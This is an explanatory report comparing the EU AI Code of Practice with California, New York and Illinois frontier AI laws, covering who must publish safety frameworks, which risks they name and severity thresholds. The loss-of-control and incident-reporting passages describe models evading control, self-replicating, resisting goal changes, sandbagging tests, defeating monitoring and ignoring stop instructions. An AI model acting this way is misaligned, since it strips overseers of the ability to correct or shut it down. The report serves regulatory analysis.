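# Which frontier AI risks EU and US state rules name, and how developers bound by both respond

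## Who must write a frontier AI safety framework under EU and US state law?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a very capable AI model explains how it checks the model for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers include help with making a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Developers first wrote frameworks voluntarily, and California made them a legal requirement in 2025. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators called frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted, but complained that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information.

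Four sets of rules lead large developers to write a framework. The European Union has the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and a code of practice that spells out some of the Act's duties. In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable statute, but California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois has SB 315. The EU and state rules name largely the same risks. The two exceptions are harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which only the EU names, and crimes such as extortion or theft that a model commits without human oversight, which only the three states name.

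### Frameworks and capability thresholds

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to act once a model can guide someone with an undergraduate knowledge of biology through every step of making a known pathogen. Before a release, the developer could test for this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets in planning the work. If the model adds little, the developer releases it with the ordinary safeguards. If the novices with the model come close to expert performance, the model has reached the threshold, and the developer's own rule requires further safeguards, which might include filtering dangerous biological requests and guarding the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run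 a copy) more tightly. Setting these rules in advance means the developer decides what is too dangerous before a launch date is at stake.

Legislators let developers set their own thresholds, so two developers can obey the same rule and still promise to act at quite different points. Under the state laws, a framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for recognising "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. In the EU, a developer that follows the code of practice sets similar thresholds, called systemic risk tiers, for each large-scale risk. It defines the tiers mostly by what the model can do and includes at least one that the model has not yet reached.

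### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider of such a model has duties on documentation and copyright under Article 53. Article 55 adds four duties for a much smaller group, the providers of models with systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must:

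- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can still argue that its model does not belong, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The classification does not depend on the company's revenue.

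Article 55 does not require a safety framework. The commitment to write one comes from the code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters relate to Article 53. The third chapter, Safety and Security (from here on "the Code"), relates to Article 55, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. A provider that signs commits, among other things, to write and follow a safety framework.

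Signing the GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere. Signing does not change who falls under Article 55, so a start-up can sign all three chapters and have no obligations under the third if none of its models carries systemic risk.

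A provider that refuses to sign the code of practice keeps every duty in Article 55 and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with those in the code and explain any gaps, and warned that it might receive more requests for information than signatories do. The provider does not have to follow the code's methods or write the framework it requires, but it must still show that it has assessed and mitigated the same broad class of risks. That would be hard in practice without a document much like a framework.

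As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company to have refused, and it had announced its decision by the time the first names came out, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has changed since that first count of about 26, and the Commission says it updates the list as it confirms signatures.

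The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on sale before August 2025. The Commission can then demand documents and information from a provider, run its own evaluation of a model, fine the provider, and require it to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market.

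### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording and use the same two-part test for who must write a framework. First, the developer must have trained, or started training, a frontier model, meaning a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later work to adapt the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving work out of the first training run. Second, the developer and its affiliates must together have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets both parts is a large frontier developer.

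Some summaries leave out the compute test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), for example, defines large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include any sizeable bank. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* clearly put the compute test first. A developer that passes the compute test but not the revenue test is a "frontier developer", which must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents but does not need a framework. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a young company that trains a huge model just as its sales take off could also avoid the framework duty until the following January.

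A large frontier developer has to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Each law then lists the same ten subjects. Besides thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, they include:

- outside assessment of risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the response to safety incidents;
- risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the people and systems overseeing it.

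California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may make it easier for the state to challenge a vague framework.

SB 53 is the only one of the three already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its coverage may change, because California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer to keep up with the technology.

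New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced the original article with a text close to California's. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore concern a version that never took effect.

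New York's amended RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research. From the same day, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in New York, and the state has already opened a registration portal for these filings. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

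The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June 2026, and it is now law as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must begin filing disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency, which has to publish a list of those who have filed. The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. From that date, an independent third party must also audit each year whether the developer is complying with the framework and transparency rules, which California and New York do not require.

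The one-year delay will matter less than it seems because a developer large enough to be covered in Illinois is almost certainly large enough to be covered in California, and will already have published a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The statutes support that description on who must write a framework and which risks it must cover, but they differ more on other requirements. The Illinois audit is one difference. Another is that developers normally have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California.

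Federal law could still override the three state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules displace some of them. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November. The bill most likely to matter is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the three laws do. But on 19 November Trahan released an outline under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive, according to Broadband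 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). As of early December 2026, California's law is in force and the other two are due to start on schedule.

### Which developers fall under which regime

None of the three state laws names a company, and coverage depends partly on the computing power behind a developer's largest models, which developers seldom publish. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clear cases, since The Paypers lists both among the developers that must register in New York. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, and it would be surprising if none of their models had crossed 10^26 operations, but their entries below are inferences. The entry for xAI is also an inference,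 and the revenue of other companies Musk controls would count towards the $500 million threshold. The French developer Mistral is a much smaller business. In the EU, signing the Code creates work only for a company whose model carries systemic risk.

| Developer | EU position | State frontier laws | Regimes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed the Code | Covered | Both |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed the Code | Revenue test met, compute test probably met | Probably both |
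| xAI | Signed the Code, but not the other two chapters | Both tests probably met | Probably both |
| Meta | Did not sign; must show compliance with Article 55 by other means for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU | Revenue test met, compute test probably met | Probably both, but without the Code |
| Mistral AI | Signed the Code | Covered only if it passes both tests, which is doubtful | Probably the EU's only |
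| The other 15 signatories, such as Aleph Alpha and IBM | Signed the Code, which applies only if they have a systemic-risk model | Some, such as IBM, meet the revenue test; the compute test is doubtful for all | Probably neither |
| A large frontier developer that keeps its models off the EU market | Outside the AI Act's rules for these models | Covered | State laws only |

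## Where do the European and American risk lists agree?

A developer bound by both the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code) and the state frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois must check its models against two lists of dangers. The European list, in Appendix 1.4 of the Code, names four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory must assess for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

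The American list is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. To meet that definition, a harm must involve mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss and must come about through one of three kinds of model conduct. The model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

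One column covers California, New York and Illinois because their definitions match in every operative phrase. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, which if anything understates the match. The texts from the Illinois General Assembly and the New York State Senate differ from AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 only in punctuation and in how they write numbers. AGORA's copy is unofficial, but Counsel Stack, a website that reproduces statutes, has the same wording for the current section of California's Business and Professions Code.

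| Subject | The Code | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems | A cyberattack by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
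| Loss of control | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do | No entry |
| Autonomous crimes | No entry | Unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
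| Size of the harm | No number; the developer judges severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Number of incidents | No rule | The harm must come from a single incident |
| The model's part | The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models | The model must "materially contribute" |
| Exclusions | None in the appendix | Publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, loss of equity value |
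| Other risks | The signatory must search for them | None |

The Code reaches further on most rows, but neither list contains the other. Two entries appear on only one list, and the three shared subjects overlap only in part. The Code clearly covers a criminal who uses a model to plan a large hack, but the states' cyber route does not. The states' route covers a model that does $2 billion of damage on its own with a crude, well-known trick, but that attack may not count as "sophisticated" under the Code. So it is safer to call one list broader on a given subject than broader overall.

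Signatories to the Code must also add any other risks they find to its four, whereas the state framework duty covers only the three harm routes, however serious a danger outside them may be. The Code's individual entries are open-ended too, because its glossary treats the items listed after "including" as a minimum.

### CBRN weapons

The Code and the state laws both cover a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen as well as a specialist could. They differ on models that give weaker help, because the Code compares what people can do with and without the model, while the state laws go by the quality of the assistance.

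Suppose that, in a pathogen test like the one described earlier, novices with a search engine get 20% of the steps right, novices with the model get 55%, and specialists get 90%. The model has nearly tripled the novices' score, so it has significantly lowered the barrier on almost any reading of the Code. It is much harder to call the help expert-level, because novices using the model still score far below specialists.

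The opposite case is also possible. If specialists use the model and their score rises from 90% to 92%, the model may well be giving expert-level assistance, but it has hardly lowered a barrier for anyone. Under the Code, the question would then be whether the model significantly increased the harm those specialists could do. This case is mostly theoretical, since a model good enough to advise specialists will usually help novices too. The first case matters more, because an improving model will probably pass through that stage before reaching expert level. A developer that follows the Code therefore has reason to set its capability threshold lower than the state laws alone would suggest.

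The Code also covers more kinds of activity. It lists the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or related materials, while the states list only the creation or release of a weapon. If a model helped smugglers buy a stolen radioactive source, the Code would plainly apply, but under state law someone would have to argue that buying the material was part of creating a weapon. The Code also covers accidents, such as a laboratory following a model's bad advice and letting a dangerous virus escape. The states' weapons category would not cover that accident because the laboratory has not made a weapon.

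The most relevant exclusion in the state laws covers risk from a model's answers when the public can already get the same information, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a broadly capable model). Repeating a textbook chapter therefore doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under these laws.

The exclusion for public information probably does not apply when a model turns fifty scattered papers into one ordered protocol with the mistakes removed. The case is difficult because a developer could argue that every fact was already public, but the exclusion depends on the form of the information as well as its content, and nobody could have found that protocol anywhere. The same goes for a model that works out why a particular person's experiment keeps failing. A developer also cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, since another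 foundation model does not count as a public source.

The Code has no such exclusion, but it compares people with and without the model, which has partly the same effect because a model that adds nothing to an ordinary web search does not lower any barrier.

### Cyberattacks

The texts differ most on hacking. The Code's entry is mainly about tools for attackers. Its examples are automatically discovering vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use), generating exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), operational use, and scaling up attacks. The typical case is a human criminal who uses the model throughout.

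In the state laws, the condition that there be no meaningful human oversight comes before both the word "cyberattack" and the list of crimes, so it applies to both. The provision therefore does not cover an attack that a person supervises, however large, which leaves out the most familiar form of AI-assisted hacking, in which criminals work with a capable assistant. None of the three laws defines "meaningful" or "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether they cover an attack in which a person names a target and then leaves the model to work alone for a week.

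California's SB 53 can arguably be read more broadly. The legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as their first example. Criminals who hack with a model are surely using it maliciously. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

But a court can more easily use findings to interpret unclear words than to remove clear ones, and the condition that there be no meaningful oversight clearly excludes supervised attacks. The argument is also weaker in New York, where the matching finding mentions catastrophic risks without giving the examples, and in Illinois, where the act has no findings. A developer could fairly safely treat human-led hacking as outside all three laws.

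The state laws cover some attacks that the Code's wording may miss. Suppose an unsupervised model tries default passwords on millions of devices and wipes every one it gets into. This takes no sophistication, and the state laws do not require any. The Code's entry does, so a signatory might say that it excludes this attack despite the large scale. The signatory would probably still have to assess the danger as loss of control if nobody had told the model to attack, or as a further risk found in its own search.

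Because of these differences, developers need to test more under the Code than under the state laws. Both cover whether a model can carry out a damaging attack without help, but the Code also covers how much better human attackers become with the model. A model that fails at every attack it attempts alone could still save a mediocre criminal group months of work.

### Loss of control

The Code describes loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists ways this might happen, including misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what people intended), self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomously building or improving AI systems. It also lists deception, which the glossary defines to include a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it.

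The state laws address loss of control in a single phrase, about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evading is something the model does, so the phrase does not easily cover other ways people might lose control. For example, a hospital network might hand so much of its scheduling and record-keeping to a model that no one could switch it off without endangering patients. This falls within the Code's wording but probably outside the state phrase, because the model would not have evaded anyone.

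The word "user" may make the state laws broader than the Code in another case. An AI agent managing a company's accounts might ignore the company's instruction to stop, while its developer could still cut off access from the developer's own servers. The agent would have evaded its user's control, but it is arguable whether humans would have lost the ability to shut it down under the Code, since the developer could still do so.

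The Code and the state laws also treat harm differently. Under the Code, developers must assess loss of control as a risk in itself, without having to predict how many people would die. Under the state laws, a model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing is a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. That may not be hard to show for a very capable model, but the developer still has to explain how the escape could lead to the harm.

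The states are stricter about reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control that causes a single injury. They also include cases without injury where a model uses deceptive techniques to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report an early sign of loss of control long before it could show that 50 people were in danger.

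### How severe the harm must be

A danger must meet every condition in the state definition to count. The risk must be foreseeable and material, which rules out remote possibilities. The developer's work with the model must also materially contribute to the harm, though the laws do not define how large a contribution is material. If a gang attacks with ordinary malware and uses a model only to correct the spelling in its ransom note, the contribution is surely too small.

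The harm must also exceed either the casualty figure or the property damage figure. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough, but exactly 50 casualties would not. An incident with 45 casualties and $950 million in damage would not qualify, because it falls short of both figures and the laws do not add casualties and damage together.

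Property may be "tangible or intangible", which should include data and software as well as buildings. But a fall in the value of equity, such as shares, does not count. Without that exclusion, a minor unsupervised attack that took 1% off the value of a $200 billion company would pass the $1 billion threshold. The laws do not expressly address lost sales, so a developer cannot be sure whether sales lost during a week of closed shops count as a loss of property.

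The definition also has two narrower exclusions. One covers risk from lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military cyber operation, but does not mention foreign governments or the states' own agencies. The other covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which mostly repeats the general test.

California has a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk for whistleblowers. It refers to foundation models, which need not have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, rather than frontier models. The law therefore protects an employee who handles safety incidents at a frontier developer and reports a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models.

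The Code sets no figure for deaths or financial losses. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk uses looser terms, such as a "significant impact on the Union market" and effects that can spread "at scale". Under the Code's recitals, signatories should still consider the probability and severity of harm when resolving doubts about the risk list in good faith. A signatory must estimate both, but it may use words such as "moderate" or "critical" rather than euros or lives. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin for its own errors, and gives the AI Office its reasons.

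A signatory to the Code cannot drop a cyber risk on the ground that the worst likely loss is $900 million. The state figures are less exact in practice than they look, because a developer has to predict the cost of an attack that has not happened, by unknown attackers, and two honest forecasts could easily fall on opposite sides of $1 billion. The Code leaves more to judgement, but it also requires the signatory to record that judgement for a regulator.

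The Code's reporting rules also cover harms far below the state figures. A signatory normally has 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved in one person's death, and two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### The Code's search for other risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code has two parts. A signatory must take the four specified systemic risks as given, and it must also look for others. The search has three steps:

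1. Compile a list of risks that the model might create and that might be systemic. The starting points are five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. Decide which of them are systemic risks that stem from the model.

The appendix gives many examples for the first step, including harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and the spread of child sexual abuse material. For the second step, the Code gives a non-exhaustive checklist of 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to plan far ahead to the number of people who use it.

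The third step will exclude most everyday harms, because a systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale.

The appendix's examples also include fake sexual images of real people. Cheap image generators far behind the frontier can already make them, so a signatory might reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to its advanced model. The use of one model for trading by thousands of financial firms is a stronger candidate for a risk specific to advanced models, because firms would trust only a very capable model with such work. If the model made the same mistake at every firm on the same day, the damage could spread across the market within hours.

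Signatories must also consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, so the Office can raise a new danger informally. A state would need to pass an amendment to add a fourth harm route.

A signatory that identifies a further risk must test for it, estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable, as it must for the four specified risks. The main difference is that signatories must use systemic risk tiers as thresholds for those four, but may use other criteria for any other risk that tiers do not suit.

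The search is weak because each company assesses itself. A signatory that wants to avoid extra work may conclude that nothing qualifies. But it must describe its search in the report it sends the AI Office on each model, so the regulator can see how thorough the search was.

The state laws have no equivalent. They define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, which can arise only through the three harm routes. If conversations with a chatbot worsened the mental health of a million teenagers, a signatory might have to treat that as a systemic risk, but it would fit none of the state routes. A company may still cover such harms in its framework.

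### A $1.5 billion ransomware campaign

An invented case illustrates these differences. Before releasing a model, a developer considers a scenario in which a criminal group uses it to attack a large logistics company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model finds the flaw in the company's systems and writes the malicious code. The criminals choose the target, approve each step and negotiate the payment. The company pays a $200 million ransom, spends $900 million replacing ruined systems and data, and loses $400 million in sales.

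Under the state laws, the scenario is not a catastrophic risk because it fits none of the listed routes to harm. It does not involve CBRN weapons, and humans supervised the cyberattack from start to finish. The scenario does meet the other conditions. The model's contribution is clearly material, there is only one incident, and the ransom and replacement costs total $1.1 billion, which is enough even if lost sales do not count.

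A state attorney general might try the third route, arguing that the model evaded its developer's control when the criminals tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The argument is strained, because the law requires the model itself to evade control, and here it was following its user's instructions.

Under the Code, the scenario counts as cyber offence regardless of the total losses. If the model makes such an attack significantly easier or more damaging, the developer must assess the risk and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

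If the criminals instead start the model and leave it to choose the victim, break in and collect the ransom unsupervised, the loss is still $1.5 billion. The scenario now qualifies as a catastrophic risk under the states' second route, provided that one instruction at the start does not count as meaningful oversight. It is still cyber offence under the Code.

The result could change again if the unsupervised model attacked 300 smaller companies and cost each of them $5 million. The total loss would be the same, but each company's loss would be 1/200 of the state figure. If every break-in is a separate incident, there is no catastrophic risk under the state laws. Those laws do not define "single incident", so the answer would depend heavily on the facts. If the model reached all 300 companies at once through one corrupted software update, an attorney general could fairly call it a single incident.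 Three hundred separate break-ins over a year would be much harder to treat as one.

The Code has no such rule, and it lists scaling up attacks as one way a model can enable cyber offence. A signatory therefore could not dismiss the risk on the grounds that each victim lost only a little. If the signatory argued that $5 million attacks were too simple to be "sophisticated", it would still have to consider them in its search for risks, where the Code gives economic security as an example.

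The single-incident rule is less of a loophole before a release than this version suggests, because the state definition covers what a model might foreseeably do. A model that can break into 300 companies unsupervised can probably also attack one supplier on which all 300 depend. If the developer can foresee that attack, its framework must address the risk. The rule matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether 300 small thefts together count as a critical safety incident that it must report.

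## Why is harmful manipulation on the European list only?

Harmful manipulation can do serious damage without hurting anyone physically or destroying property. For example, a model could help someone mislead a country's voters into electing a government they would not otherwise have chosen. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover that kind of damage. The state frontier laws do not cover it because they count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

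### What the definition covers

The fourth entry in Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code) covers models that enable the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, whether the target is a large population or a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. Of these terms, the Code's glossary defines only "deception", so signatories have to work out most of the meaning themselves.

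"Strategic" implies that somebody is pursuing an aim. If a chatbot flatters its users so much that a million of them grow more certain of false claims, it has distorted beliefs on a large scale, but nobody planned it, so the entry probably does not apply. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief, cite conversations with flattering models that led some users to delusions and self-harm. They look to the Code's search for other risks, rather than to this entry, to catch such cases.

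"Distortion" is harder to define, because ordinary persuasion changes beliefs too. If a health service's AI adviser persuaded five million smokers to quit, using arguments chosen for each person, it would have changed behaviour deliberately, on a large scale and through personalised targeting. Yet hardly anyone would call the result a distortion if the arguments were true and the smokers knew who was making them and why. The Code gives one clue by singling out influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect" and influence over many turns of conversation. But it introduces both with "particularly", so open persuasion in a single message could still count.

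Harmful manipulation can target a large population, for which the Code gives no number, or a few people who make important decisions, such as ministers, judges or central bankers. Suppose a model poses as a defence minister's trusted former colleague and spends six months convincing the minister that a neighbouring country is about to attack. Deceiving that one person could lead to war. A definition based only on audience size would miss this case.

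Deception is the only listed means that requires a falsehood. The glossary describes deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Personalised targeting can work with true statements alone. For example, a model could show every anxious parent in a city nothing but accurate reports of crimes near their child's school, until most parents believed that crime was rising sharply in a year when it fell.

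The CBRN and cyber entries mention "malicious actors", but the manipulation entry does not, so it could cover a governing party or an advertiser as easily as a hostile intelligence service. The entry ends with two harms, damage to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". An example would be telling voters from one ethnic minority that police will check their papers at the polling station. The drafters wrote that these harms "could" follow, so they are not conditions. A campaign that persuaded ten million people to put their savings into a worthless investment would fit the rest of the entry even if it had nothing to do with an election.

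### How the entry got through four drafts

The independent experts who chaired the drafting kept manipulation on the main list in every version, though they changed its wording and dropped other risks.

| Version | Entry on manipulation | Risks on the main list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation that threatens democratic processes or trust in the media | Six |
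| Second draft, December 2024 | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", with election interference as an example | Five |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Four |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Four |

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. Some early critics disliked the whole list. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned in *EU AI Act* that work on the listed categories would draw resources away from risks better supported by recent evidence. It also thought that testing a model without regard to where people use it was the wrong way to handle many of the risks.

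The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the chairs' criteria for choosing which risks to list. Beyond the conditions in the AI Act, they looked for risks that major international frameworks recognised, that a provider could assess at the level of the model, and that somebody had already shown how to assess, at least in part. They accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. These criteria are the closest thing to an official justification for listing manipulation, but the chairs applied them to the list as a whole and did not show how manipulation met each one. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* predicted that the election example would be difficult to apply, because the provider would have wide discretion to decide whether interference had met the threshold.

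The biggest argument was over the third draft, which kept manipulation on the main list but moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, alongside privacy. The digital rights group CDT called this a step backwards in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The complaint went too far on democracy, because assessing harmful manipulation was still mandatory. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document that the AI evaluation group based mainly on the third draft, covers manipulation alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. None of these critics wanted manipulation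 removed. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) used it as an example of why companies should have to disclose more about how they expect people to use their models.

The push to remove it came from companies. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to move manipulation to the sections where providers would only be encouraged to consider it. The paper gave three grounds:

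- manipulation is not specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models;
- it depends on how a company builds the model into a product, so a developer can hardly measure it on the model alone;
- the AI Act already prohibits manipulative AI systems.

Timestamps in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) suggest but do not prove that Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper. If it did, Microsoft later signed the Code with the harmful manipulation entry still in it. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy blog, made a milder objection in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, arguing that the wording was too broad for a model-level assessment unless the drafters tied it to manipulation specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.

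The chairs kept the entry, and its final wording is in some ways wider than the second draft's. It covers individual decision-makers as well as whole populations, and it no longer mentions autonomy or other advanced capabilities. It also covers "significantly enhancing" someone's ability to persuade or deceive, which suggests comparing what people can do with and without the model. This partly meets the industry's request, since a model that adds nothing to existing tools would fall outside that part of the entry. In their statement on the final text, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but do not discuss manipulation.

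The final Code dropped the optional tier, but Appendix 1.4 still singles out four risks, including manipulation. Torchio and Goodger are therefore only partly right that the contentious risk taxonomy is gone.

Once the Code was final, the main complaint was that the manipulation entry was too thin. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomed the entry as a starting point but found it too abstract to act on. The group wanted the entry to name disinformation, targeted political advertising and fake audio and video. It also wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections, modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. It wrongly claimed that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation. Appendix 1.1 also lists "democratic processes" among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other risks.

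### The AI Act's definition and its ban on manipulative practices

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and election manipulation fits both. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That condition is harder to meet, because people lied to voters long before AI existed and less advanced models can also write false news stories.

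The chairs answered in the second draft by tying manipulation to capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. A weak model can produce a thousand copies of one false story, but it takes a much better one to hold a thousand separate conversations for weeks and change tactics when a voter grows suspicious. This link to advanced capabilities probably explains why manipulation stayed on the main list when discrimination did not. CDT thinks the chairs read the Act too narrowly and that a large model's reach should count as well as its novelty. It also argues that discrimination would pass the narrow test, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

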